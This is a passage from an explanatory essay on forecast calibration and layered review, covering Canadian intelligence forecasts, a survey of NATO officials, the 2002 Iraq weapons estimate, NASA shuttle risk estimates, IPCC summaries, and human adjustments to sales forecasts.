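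The average forecast was within one point of the base rate, so the analysts weren't generally overstating or understating how often events would happen. They could still have exaggerated threats, because the forecasts covered all sorts of events and some predicted that something wouldn't happen.

The analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers, with a median of 7.1 points against 4.4 for less important ones. They were also more underconfident on harder questions (10.6 points against 4.4), but importance still made a difference after the researchers allowed for difficulty. Discrimination was about the same for important and less important questions. The analysts therefore seem to have known as much about the important questions but stated it less firmly, as people might if they feared being confidently wrong. They still made few forecasts between 0.4 and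 0.6, so they weren't simply playing safe.

Mandel and Barnes corrected much of the underconfidence afterwards by raising the odds of every forecast to the power of 2.2, which turns 75% into 92%. The typical gap fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. Since the correction leaves discrimination unchanged, the Brier score would fall to about 0.060. They chose the power using the same forecasts they tested it on, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones, and they advise other organisations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. Readers who have learned to adjust for a unit's underconfidence would also have to stop, or the forecasts would be corrected twice.

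A simpler version used only the analysts' nine original values and reduced the gap to 4.6 points. It also turned 90% into 100% and 10% into 0%, which does little harm to average calibration but leaves readers no reason to prepare for the less likely outcome.

These figures may understate how cautious the analysts were. About 16% of the forecasts that could have had a probability had none, because they used words such as "could" or "might". Of those with a probability, about 20% had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the forecast was imprecise. Vague wording protects a forecaster from blame and keeps the forecast out of the main results. When Mandel and Barnes counted the forecasts without probabilities as 50%, the Brier score rose to 0.097, which is still good.

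*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) converted a larger collection of 3,622 forecasts from words into numbers. Vagueness was more common in this collection, and only 2,013 of the forecasts (56%) could be scored. Those were again well calibrated and somewhat underconfident.

Policymakers never saw the numbers because the unit left them out of its finished reports. According to an article in Policy Options, analysts could still use the numbers to remember what their words were supposed to mean. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed a decade of this research and found high accuracy and underconfidence whether or not analysts had assigned numbers. But they also found that accuracy fell substantially when readers relied on their own interpretations of the words. The good calibration therefore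 applies to the probabilities the unit meant, which may differ from what policymakers understood.

The data include no probabilities from before the managers' review, so they can't show what the review did. Suppose events given a 75% chance in finished forecasts happen 90% of the time. The analyst might have started at 90% and been lowered by a manager, started at 65% and been raised, or started at 75% and been left alone. The final record would be the same in all three cases, although the review made the forecast worse in the first, improved it in the second and had no effect in the third.

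### Officials who answered alone

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found the opposite bias in a survey of 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four military education programmes between 2015 and 2023, and about three-quarters were serving officers. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the probability that each was true, for a total of 63,130 estimates. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but about 2,500 of the estimates were forecasts.

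When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have done better by being less certain about every answer.

The officials were also too ready to believe a statement was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions the total averaged 110%. An executive who asks how likely a supplier is to be late might therefore come away thinking a delay is more likely than if they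 had asked how likely the supplier is to be on time.

The officials' overconfidence doesn't seem to come from having to use percentages or from being asked about facts rather than forecasts. Officials who used phrases instead of percentages were wrong on 32% of the statements they called "almost certain". The forecasts were even more overconfident than the factual answers, though Friedman couldn't ensure that the two sets were equally difficult.

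Some officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who weren't told this, and almost all the improvement came from stating less certainty. Their score was still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

### What explains the difference?

The two groups have opposite biases, but they differ less in boldness than those biases suggest. This is based on a rough comparison, using the published figures, of how confident each group was in the answer it favoured.

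| | Canadian analysts | Surveyed officials |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the judgments | Their own intelligence reports | Questions set by a researcher |
| Review by others | Yes | No |
| Average confidence in the favoured answer | About 86% | About 78% (without the warning) |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.280 |
| Bias | Underconfident | Overconfident |

The Canadian analysts were bolder than the officials but still underconfident, because they were right even more often than they said. The officials were overconfident because they were right much less often. Someone who is right 94% of the time can't be overconfident by more than six percentage points on average, because confidence can't exceed 100%.

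Part of the gap in accuracy must come from how the questions were selected. The analysts wrote about regions they studied for a living, and only forecasts with clear wording and clear outcomes were scored. The officials answered whatever questions were on the survey, quickly and from memory. Tetlock and Mellers write that people generally tend to be overconfident where they know little and underconfident where they know a lot, which fits both results.

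Mandel and Barnes argue that the Canadian forecasts weren't simply easy. Underconfidence was larger on the harder questions, but it should have been smaller if easy questions had caused it. In their 2017 collection, analysts did as well on the main judgments highlighted in reports as on the rest. These are good reasons to think that a few trivial forecasts didn't produce the results, but they don't show that the forecasts were as hard as the survey questions. Even on the "harder" forecasts, analysts gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't about 91% of the time.

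Accountability is another possible explanation. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, while the surveyed officials didn't have to defend their answers. Friedman suggests that organisations may curb their members' natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it. The analysts' greater underconfidence on important questions supports this, since mistakes on those questions would have had worse consequences for them.

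Kelly and Mandel provide a partial test in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024). They asked 70 Canadian analysts about city populations, with little pressure to justify the answers, and expected overconfidence. But on true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident by an average of 12 points across tests before and after a training course. The analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population, as only about 56% of the ranges did.

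Underconfidence can therefore occur without a manager's review, at least on questions that analysts mostly get right. Before the training, they answered 80% of the true-or-false questions correctly. They might have brought cautious habits from work, where accountability is strong, so the experiment doesn't rule out a longer-term effect of accountability. But the same people were too cautious on one task and too bold on another, so a general professional norm of caution can't explain everything.

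Reviewed forecasts can also be overconfident. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments that Kent's board once approved. The early judgments were quite overconfident, and later ones were better. Another study, of 99 forecasts by US analysts, found overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others.

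Differences in feedback probably explain little, since intelligence organisations rarely score their forecasts and the surveyed officials told Friedman that such feedback was new to them. Feedback could still improve both groups' calibration. Mandel and Barnes note that weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who learn outcomes quickly, are very well calibrated.

Friedman advises officials to treat a likely outcome as closer to 60% than 90%, and an unlikely one as closer to 40% than 10%. But changing all the Canadian forecasts to 60% or 40% would have worsened their Brier score from 0.074 to about 0.17. Kelly and Mandel found a similar problem with the commercial training course, which made analysts less confident on both tasks. This improved their ranges but made their true-or-false answers more underconfident.

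### When answering to others helps

Whether accountability improves judgment depends on what people have to answer for and to whom. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, review the conditions under which it reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and are under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

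Each condition removes an easier way to satisfy the audience. An analyst who doesn't know what the executive thinks about the supplier has to anticipate objections from both sides, which means looking for weaknesses in their own argument. If the executive has already called the supplier reliable, the analyst can satisfy them by agreeing, and may report a 50% chance of delay while believing it is 70%. And if the analyst told the executive last week that the chance was 30%, new evidence of trouble is also evidence that the analyst was wrong, so they have a reason to explain it away.

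Conformity therefore makes forecasts bolder if the boss is known to want a clear answer, and more cautious if the boss is known to dislike surprises. Tetlock and Mellers also describe herding, in which people stay close to the consensus because an organisation can't fire everyone for the same mistake. An executive who sees several matching estimates may mistake a shared fear of standing out for independent support.

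Tetlock and Mellers summarise research in which accountability sometimes improved the calibration of people's probability estimates and made them pay more attention to evidence against their views. In other experiments, it made people pay more attention to irrelevant details, persist with failing projects, or avoid risk and ambiguity indiscriminately. An analyst who avoids ambiguity could leave a useful but uncertain warning out of a report.

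It also matters whether people answer for their reasoning or for their results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people and 137 questions about world events. They randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of accountability:

- Outcome accountability depended only on forecasting accuracy.
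- Process accountability depended on how useful other forecasters found a participant's written reasoning, and on visible effort such as updating forecasts and including links.
- Hybrid accountability gave equal weight to both.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. Outcome accountability produced the best score, 0.277, followed by 0.297 for the hybrid and 0.330 for process accountability. In a separate comparison, forecasters with no accountability scored 0.411, against 0.282 for those accountable for outcomes. This difference is less reliable because the two groups weren't properly matched and the people without accountability received no feedback.

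Feedback may also explain some of the first difference. People accountable for outcomes received accuracy scores about three times a month, while those accountable for process learned what had happened but didn't see their accuracy scores until the tournament ended. The scores measure overall accuracy, so they don't show which group was better calibrated. The explanations that process accountability encouraged did more to improve other people's forecasts, an advantage that could matter in a review chain.

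At first, sign-off mostly holds people accountable for their process. The executive must approve the judgment before anyone knows whether the delivery will be late, so they can examine only the evidence and the argument. Analysts may then focus on looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers warn that such reviews can become rituals that protect an organisation from criticism.

People can also manipulate measures based on later outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid for services early to produce steady growth. A manager responsible for a unit's average Brier score could similarly improve it by adding easy forecasts, such as whether a reliable supplier will deliver on time. Judging each approval separately can make people too cautious. If an executive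 approves claims with a correctly stated 90% probability, about one in ten will still turn out to be false. If each of those errors leads to a reprimand, the executive has a reason to approve less and the analysts have a reason to hedge more, even though the probabilities were right.

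## When has layered review erased doubt?

The Canadian forecasts came out of review slightly too cautious, but an estimate US intelligence agencies issued in October 2002 was far too sure. The agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no active programmes and no stockpiles beyond some pre-1991 munitions.

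The fullest account of the review is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), which draws on interviews with more than 200 people. The committee's staff compared the estimate's wording with the evidence behind it. This comparison shows where doubt disappeared in the chain of review, but it doesn't measure calibration.

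### Approval in under three weeks

A National Intelligence Estimate is US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a security question. The National Intelligence Council coordinates the work, and one of its officers oversees the draft. Council staff review it, experts at each agency comment on it, and agency representatives meet to agree on a text. An agency that can't persuade the others may add a dissenting footnote. Other analysts and a panel of outside experts usually read the agreed draft before the heads of the agencies approve it. According to the council's vice chairman, the process typically takes three to six months.

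In 2002, senators asked for the estimate while Congress was debating whether to authorise a war. The officer in charge had his instructions by 12 September. To save time, he and his colleagues started from passages in earlier papers. They sent out a draft on 23 September, met the agencies' analysts for one day on 25 September, and circulated a second draft the next day. The agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October. The council skipped the review by outside experts, who its vice chairman thought would only have been "an amen chorus".

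Haste helped hide some of the disagreement. The estimate's summary described Iraq's new drones as probably intended to deliver biological agents, and only Air Force intelligence dissented. A State Department analyst agreed with the Air Force but didn't join its footnote, partly because of the rush and partly because the objection was already there. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency also agreed but thought the main text was mild enough not to need a footnote. Readers therefore saw a dissent from only one agency, although analysts at three held that view.

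Even so, the Senate committee concluded that more time would have corrected only minor inaccuracies. Many of the analysts it interviewed said they would have changed some wording but kept their main conclusions.

### From a tanker truck to 500 tons

In December 2000, the agencies put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 tons or less and had seen no sign of large-scale production since the 1991 Gulf War. In the 2002 estimate, they judged that Iraq had resumed production and probably held between 100 and 500 tons, much of it added in the past year. No agency dissented. The main new evidence was satellite images from spring 2002 showing a distinctive type of tanker truck at Iraqi ammunition sites. Analysts inferred the stockpile from the trucks in four steps.

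| Judgment | Reason for it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The truck is a sign of chemical weapons | Trucks like it accompanied chemical weapons before the Gulf War | It could also carry water for fighting fires |
| Iraq moved chemical weapons in spring 2002 | The truck stood at a barracks while cargo trucks came and went, and someone later levelled the ground | Conventional munitions also need a fire truck nearby, and levelling the ground is a common fire precaution |
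| Iraq has resumed production | It must have made the agents to fill the weapons it was moving | It might have been moving old weapons, since UN inspectors couldn't account for about 550 shells filled with mustard agent |
| Iraq has up to 500 tons, much of it new | Renewed production would have enlarged the stockpile | No intelligence report described an increase |

Each step depends on the one before it, so the doubts accumulate, as they did in the supplier example with three judgments of 0.8. The analysts also had seven reports that production had resumed, but they didn't consider these highly reliable and told the committee that they had relied largely on the images. A reader of the estimate couldn't have known how much it depended on the truck.

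The Senate committee uses the term "layering" for building mainly on previous judgments without substantial new reporting. It accepts this as a legitimate and often useful way to connect scattered evidence. It objects when analysts fail to allow for the accumulated uncertainty or to tell readers about it.

The summary at the front of the estimate expressed even more certainty, stating that Baghdad "has" chemical weapons. That sentence appears nowhere in the main text, and the equivalent passage in the 2000 assessment began with "We believe". Analysts from several agencies later told the committee that "we judge" would have reflected their views better. One of them pointed out that many readers never get past the summary.

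### Doubts too small for a footnote

According to the estimate, Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons production. At the coordination meeting, the Defense Intelligence Agency proposed deleting "primarily". The word stayed, and the agency decided the disagreement wasn't important enough for a footnote. A CIA analyst later told the Senate committee that the CIA didn't think weapons were the main reason for the expansion either. A State Department analyst thought the calculation behind the 500-ton figure was very poor, but he didn't object because the text gave the figure only as an upper limit.

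The estimate did record some larger disagreements, and not only in footnotes. The State Department's alternative view on the nuclear programme appeared at the end of the summary. The Energy Department's partial disagreement, about aluminium tubes that most agencies thought were for enriching uranium, appeared in the text itself. But the chemical section contained no dissents, so later readers could not see these smaller doubts. Several such doubts can matter a great deal when each concerns a different step of the same argument.

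The committee also blames managers, from immediate supervisors up to the director of the CIA, for not pressing analysts to question their assumptions or properly consider other explanations. This was probably in part because the managers also assumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The agencies had procedures for challenging such assumptions, including "red teams" that argue against a judgment, but nobody used them.

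A presidential commission's *Case Study* describes how this assumption took hold. Iraq had hidden weapons before, so analysts reasonably suspected that it was doing so again. Over time, they began to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of successful deception. A review chain has little chance of correcting such a belief if every reviewer starts from it. Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

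### How the public version became firmer

Three days after the agency heads approved the classified estimate, the government published an unclassified paper with nearly the same summary. Mathews and Miller's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (Carnegie Endowment, 2004) compares the two texts and finds that the unclassified paper dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. It also left out a box listing the agencies' confidence in their judgments, which had shown low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons. The Air Force's dissent on the drones became a statement about what "most analysts" believed.

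Much of this may have started as a matter of style. The officer responsible told the Senate committee that he had advised against "we" because the paper might appear without a named author, and readers wouldn't know who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" showed that everything below it was an assessment. But a 1998 government paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "Iraq probably". An editor who cuts "we" for a good reason can therefore inflate certainty by not expressing the doubt in other words.

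Some changes went beyond style. The public paper omitted the admission that the agencies had little specific information about the chemical stockpile, and added a warning that Iraq could use biological weapons "potentially against the US Homeland". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said that neither the CIA's director nor the council's acting chairman could explain who had added the warning.

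Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, slightly overstated the pattern when he told reporters that the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment comparison also lists alarming claims that the public paper left out, including one that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

One hedge moved from the main claim to a detail. The classified text put "we assess" before the claim that Iraq was again producing four named chemical agents. The public text stated the renewed production as fact and put "probably" before the agents' names. Each version has one hedge, so counting hedges would not reveal the change.

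### Lost doubt and false evidence

The estimate would still have been wrong with every caveat restored, because the analysts were overconfident about chemical weapons before anyone summarised their work. The classified version listed Iraq's possession of these weapons among the judgments in which the agencies had high confidence. The wording "We judge that Baghdad has chemical weapons" would have made clear to readers that this was an inference, but it would still have conveyed a strong belief in something false.

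Some of the evidence was misleading from the start. After the war, analysts re-examined the images of the barracks and concluded that the trucks had been doing conventional maintenance and supply work. The *Case Study* adds that Iraq may not have been moving trucks more often in 2002. The United States had begun taking more satellite pictures of the suspected sites, but some analysts didn't know this and may have mistaken the increase in photographs for an increase in activity.

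The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came almost entirely from a source code-named Curveball, who had made it up. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons rested on their confidence about biological ones. Curveball's fabrication had therefore strengthened both judgments, which a reader would have taken to be separate.

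Better review could have limited the harm even without better sources. Some CIA officers had serious doubts about Curveball before the war. Secretary of State Colin Powell never heard about these doubts, although he and his staff spent days removing dubious material from the speech he gave to the UN in February 2003.

Record-keeping failed even more plainly with another source. In May 2002, the Defense Department's human intelligence service warned other agencies that he was a fabricator, but it neither recalled his reports nor attached the warning to them. Analysts had to remember the warning and recognise which reports were his. Some months later, the estimate included his claims about mobile laboratories. A note attached to the original reports could have carried the warning to every later reader.

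### Uncertainty absorption at NASA

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon described a more general version of this problem, which they called uncertainty absorption. When someone passes on an inference without the evidence behind it, the next person can't easily check it and has to trust the sender. This can happen in a single step, whereas layering requires someone to build on the result.

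US intelligence managers often approve a report without reading the raw intelligence behind it, according to the Senate committee. Organisations can't avoid this entirely, because an executive has no time to study satellite images. Officials at the CIA's training school told the committee that managers review a new analyst's work more carefully, and often edit a senior analyst's draft without reviewing its substance.

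NASA's space shuttle programme is another well-known possible example of layered review erasing doubt. The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. Working engineers gave figures of roughly 1 in 100, and managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

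Unlike the Iraq estimate, these figures are probabilities that we can compare with outcomes. The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and two of them destroyed the vehicle and killed the crew. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The engineers' figure was therefore far better, although Feynman reported it after the accident, when hindsight may have made some engineers more pessimistic.

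It is less clear that doubt was lost before it reached managers. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes Feynman's conclusion that managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". He thought they may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding the programme, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Only the second explanation is uncertainty absorption. If managers knew the engineers' view and gave a different number anyway, the doubt had reached them and they chose not to pass it on.

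The second accident is better evidence. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the damaged shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that the investigation board found what it called "missing signals" before both accidents. These included unanalysed trends, images nobody had obtained, unvoiced concerns and information that had dropped out of briefings. The first two are failures to gather or use evidence. The last two fit uncertainty absorption more closely, because somebody had a doubt that the next person never heard.

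The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* describes a briefing slide that engineers prepared during the flight. The slide's title suggested that earlier tests gave a cautious estimate of the damage foam could do. Its last line noted that the foam in those tests had a volume of 3 cubic inches, compared with an estimated 1,920 for the piece that hit the wing, so the tests provided little evidence about this case. A manager who read only the title would have missed that limitation.

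The board also found that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for a fuller assessment. In such cases managers had no well-founded estimate to distort. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote most of the board's chapter on the parallels with *Challenger*, blames poor communication between NASA's layers of administration. She calls it "structural secrecy", according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The term describes a feature of the organisation, so it can apply even if nobody meant to hide anything.

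### Nobody investigates the successes

Official inquiries usually begin after a disaster. Suppose reviewers drop important caveats from half of all reports, whether or not the reports are right. Investigators who examine ten failed reports will find missing caveats in about five and may blame the errors on the editing. They would find about as many in ten successful reports, but their inquiry doesn't cover those.

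Cases like these show that several layers of expert review can pass on far too much certainty, and how this happens. They don't show how often it happens or whether more review makes it more likely. The Canadian record, which covers every forecast of a certain kind and not just the failures, suggests too much caution instead.

The Iraq estimate's section on missiles went through the same process in the same three weeks as the rest. The Senate committee judged that its account of Iraq's work on prohibited missiles was reasonable and matched the intelligence. Its main finding, that Iraq had deployed missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed, proved correct. Analysts had evidence from flight tests, so they needed fewer inferences than they did for chemical weapons. This suggests that the same review does more damage when the evidence is indirect, though it is only one estimate.

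Hindsight affects the testimony too. While studying the pre-war intelligence, the committee's staff tried to ignore what investigators had found in Iraq. But the analysts told them after the invasion that "we judge" would have been more accurate, and by then the analysts had good reason to wish they had sounded less certain.

### Climate summaries that keep their doubt

By contrast, summaries from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) openly express uncertainty, even though IPCC reviewers include people with strong political interests. The panel's scientists assess published research and attach graded terms to their main findings. "High confidence" reflects the strength of the evidence and the agreement among experts, and "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Experts and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers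 line by line, with the scientists who wrote it present.

*How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries* (Katharine Mach et al., 2016) examined every revision to one of these summaries. Most changes came before the final approval meeting and mainly concerned clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Changes at the meeting, the last and most political stage, put more emphasis on policy relevance, the range of examples and the nuances of expert judgment, so this stage did not simply strip out nuance.

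Reviewed summaries were often slightly longer than the first drafts but clearer, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. In the Iraq case, by contrast, the versions that lost their qualifications were the most widely read. However, Chris Field, who co-wrote the IPCC study with Mach, had co-chaired the working group whose summary the researchers followed most closely. They also studied readability and the purpose of each change, which can't show whether the panel's confidence terms are calibrated.

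Several features of the IPCC's process could help doubt survive. The graded terms are part of the finding, so someone would notice if an editor removed them for style. Under an older version of the procedures, lead authors were supposed to identify well-supported opposing views and the arguments for them at every stage of revision, which gave minority views a place in the text from the first draft onwards. The governments also disagree with one another, so if an exaggeration suits one delegation, another is likely to object. The reviewers of the Iraq estimate mostly shared one assumption and had far less time. No study has separated the effects of these differences.

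Line-by-line approval can also keep well-supported findings out of a summary. The chapter *Governmental Approval* cites the argument that this process gives member states considerable scope to shape what the summaries convey. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted the summary of the panel's latest synthesis report to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line didn't appear. The reviewers removed a strong claim and left the expressions of doubt unchanged. Every remaining sentence may carry the right confidence term, but a policymaker who reads only the summary can't tell which well-supported findings are missing.

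## Do human adjustments improve statistical and AI forecasts?

Sales departments and weather services often keep the computer's original forecast alongside the one people issue after reviewing it. Outcomes are known within days or weeks, so researchers can measure the effect of the human changes, which they couldn't do with the Canadian intelligence forecasts. The rain studies measure calibration directly, while the sales and hurricane studies mainly measure accuracy.

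### Sales forecasts in four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Software produced a demand forecast for each product, and staff then met to decide whether to change it. In three of the four companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more, and small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

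*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives the errors before and after the changes. Staff changed about 70% of the three manufacturers' forecasts and 10% of the retailer's. For those changed forecasts only, the table shows the average gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. The "no-change" forecast repeats the previous period's sales.

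| Forecasts that staff changed | Number | No-change forecast | Software | After staff changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that staff changes to the manufacturers' forecasts reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. They add that banning upward changes would have raised the gain to more than 20 points. Judging from the table, that figure seems to cover only the downward changes. Averaged over all the forecasts that staff changed, the gain would be about nine points.

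The percentages also exaggerate the harm from upward changes. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high can miss by any amount. The median error, which extreme misses barely affect, fell from 20.2% to 17.6% after the manufacturers' upward changes. Much of the increase in average error therefore seems to come from a minority of very bad forecasts.

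A change in the right direction improves a forecast if it is less than twice as large as it should be. If the software forecasts 600 units and the company sells 650, any number between 600 and 700 is an improvement. A change in the wrong direction always makes the forecast worse, and 34% of the manufacturers' upward changes and 28% of their downward ones went the wrong way. Of the upward changes that followed a wrong one, 43% were also wrong, which is more than would be expected if staff had been right about events and wrong only about their timing.

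The larger half of the manufacturers' upward changes went in the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the smaller half. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large change takes courage, so people make one only when they have a good reason. They suspect that forecasters make some small changes just to show they are doing something. A consultant told them that people change more of the forecasts that come up early in a meeting and approve later ones with little scrutiny.

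These forecasts are single numbers, so the nearest equivalent to calibration is whether sales rise as much as the forecasts do. When people had raised a manufacturer's forecast, an extra 100 units in the final forecast went with only 75 to 94 extra units of sales, depending on the company. The high forecasts were too high, which resembles overconfidence.

The retailer's staff were often estimating something other than expected sales when they made the upward changes that look so inaccurate. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, they might write 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. This is a sensible way to decide how much to order, but they called the result a forecast, so another manager could have mistaken it for expected sales. An analyst who raises the estimated probability of a late delivery because delays are expensive creates the same confusion.

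### What each step adds

Forecast value added is the reduction in error from one step of a forecasting process to the next. *Forecast value added* (2013) presents this measure as a reality check on a company's forecasting practices. Reviewing forecasts can take considerable effort. The drug company in the four-firm study held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

For the manufacturers' upward changes, the software added 10.7 points of accuracy over the no-change forecast and the staff then removed 10.5. The manufacturers would have done about as well by repeating last month's sales. For the retailer's downward changes, the software made the forecast 16.4 points worse than the no-change forecast and the staff recovered 12.4. The staff's changes look valuable when compared only with the software's forecast, but the final forecast was still less accurate than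 repeating last week's sales.

The retailer's staff tended to change forecasts that the software had got wrong, so the retailer's rows make its software look worse than it was overall. But even on the forecasts staff left alone, the software's average error was 19.3%, compared with 17.5% for the no-change forecast.

Results are mixed at other companies too. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products.

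An organisation could apply the same method to probabilities by calculating the Brier score before and after each reviewer. It would also need to score calibration and discrimination separately, because a reviewer can improve one while worsening the other.

### Forecasts that have to add up

A company usually needs forecasts at several levels, such as each region and the whole country. Suppose software forecasts sales of 60 in the north, 40 in the south and 100 nationally. The northern manager raises the northern forecast to 70. The regional forecasts now add up to 110, so the warehouses, which use them, will prepare for 110 while the factory, which uses the national forecast, makes 100.

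Forecast reconciliation adjusts the numbers until they add up again. The company could raise the national forecast to 110, or keep it at 100 and shrink both regions in proportion. A third method uses all the forecasts and moves the less reliable ones further. If their errors are unrelated, each forecast moves by:

change = gap × its own error variance / sum of all the error variances

The gap is 10. Suppose the typical errors (standard deviations) are 6 for the north, 8 for the south and 10 for the national forecast, so the variances are 36, 64 and 100. The north falls by 1.8 to 68.2, the south falls by 3.2 to 36.8, and the national forecast rises by 5 to 105.

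If the manager had heard about a new customer who will buy 10 units, the right forecasts were 70, 40 and 110, and reconciliation has cancelled half of the national increase and cut the southern forecast for no reason. If the manager was merely optimistic, the original forecasts were right, and reconciliation has wrongly added half of the manager's increase to the national forecast. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so someone has to ask why the manager changed the number and, if the reason is good, update the national forecast as well.

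Probability distributions must meet a stricter condition. *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation with Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization* (2023) calls them coherent if the distribution for the total equals the distribution of the sum of its parts. The distribution of that sum depends on how the regions' sales move together. If sales in two regions have standard deviations of 6 and 8, the total has a standard deviation of 10 when they are independent, but 14 when they always rise and fall together. If a company assumed independence in the second case, its 90% range for national sales would contain the true figure only 76% of the time, assuming bell-shaped distributions, even if both regional forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

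*Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) describes a method that starts with the separate forecast distributions and keeps only the combinations that add up. In the example, this reduces the standard deviation of the national forecast from 10 to 7.1. The reduction is justified if the national and regional forecasts use separate evidence. But if they rely on the same sales records and make the same errors, the true standard deviation is still 10, and the new 90% range would again contain the actual figure only about three-quarters of the time. Counting the same evidence twice also makes two reviewers overconfident when both repeat one AI answer.

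Reconciliation can also correct miscalibration. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2023) cites a proof that, for bell curves and related distributions, a linear adjustment can recover the correct distribution even if the original forecasts have the wrong centre and width. The proof shows that such an adjustment exists, but a company would still have to estimate it from past errors, which provide little information about the effect of a manager who has just started changing the numbers.

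*Hierarchies Everywhere* (2022) proposes calibrating each forecast separately before reconciling them, which allows human judgments about individual items. If the northern manager's forecasts usually run high, calibration could correct them before reconciliation spreads the error to the southern forecasts.

*Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) reports a recommendation to compare distributions before and after reconciliation with measures such as the energy score. This score is the average distance between the forecast's possible outcomes and the actual outcome, minus half the average distance between the possible outcomes. Lower scores are better, but like the Brier score, the energy score doesn't measure calibration alone.

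### Rain probabilities

Weather forecasters have published probabilities of rain for decades, and each forecast can soon be compared with the actual weather. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked about 169,000 forecasts for 42 US locations between November 2004 and January 2006. At The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, human forecasters edited the computer's output up to six days ahead but rarely beyond that.

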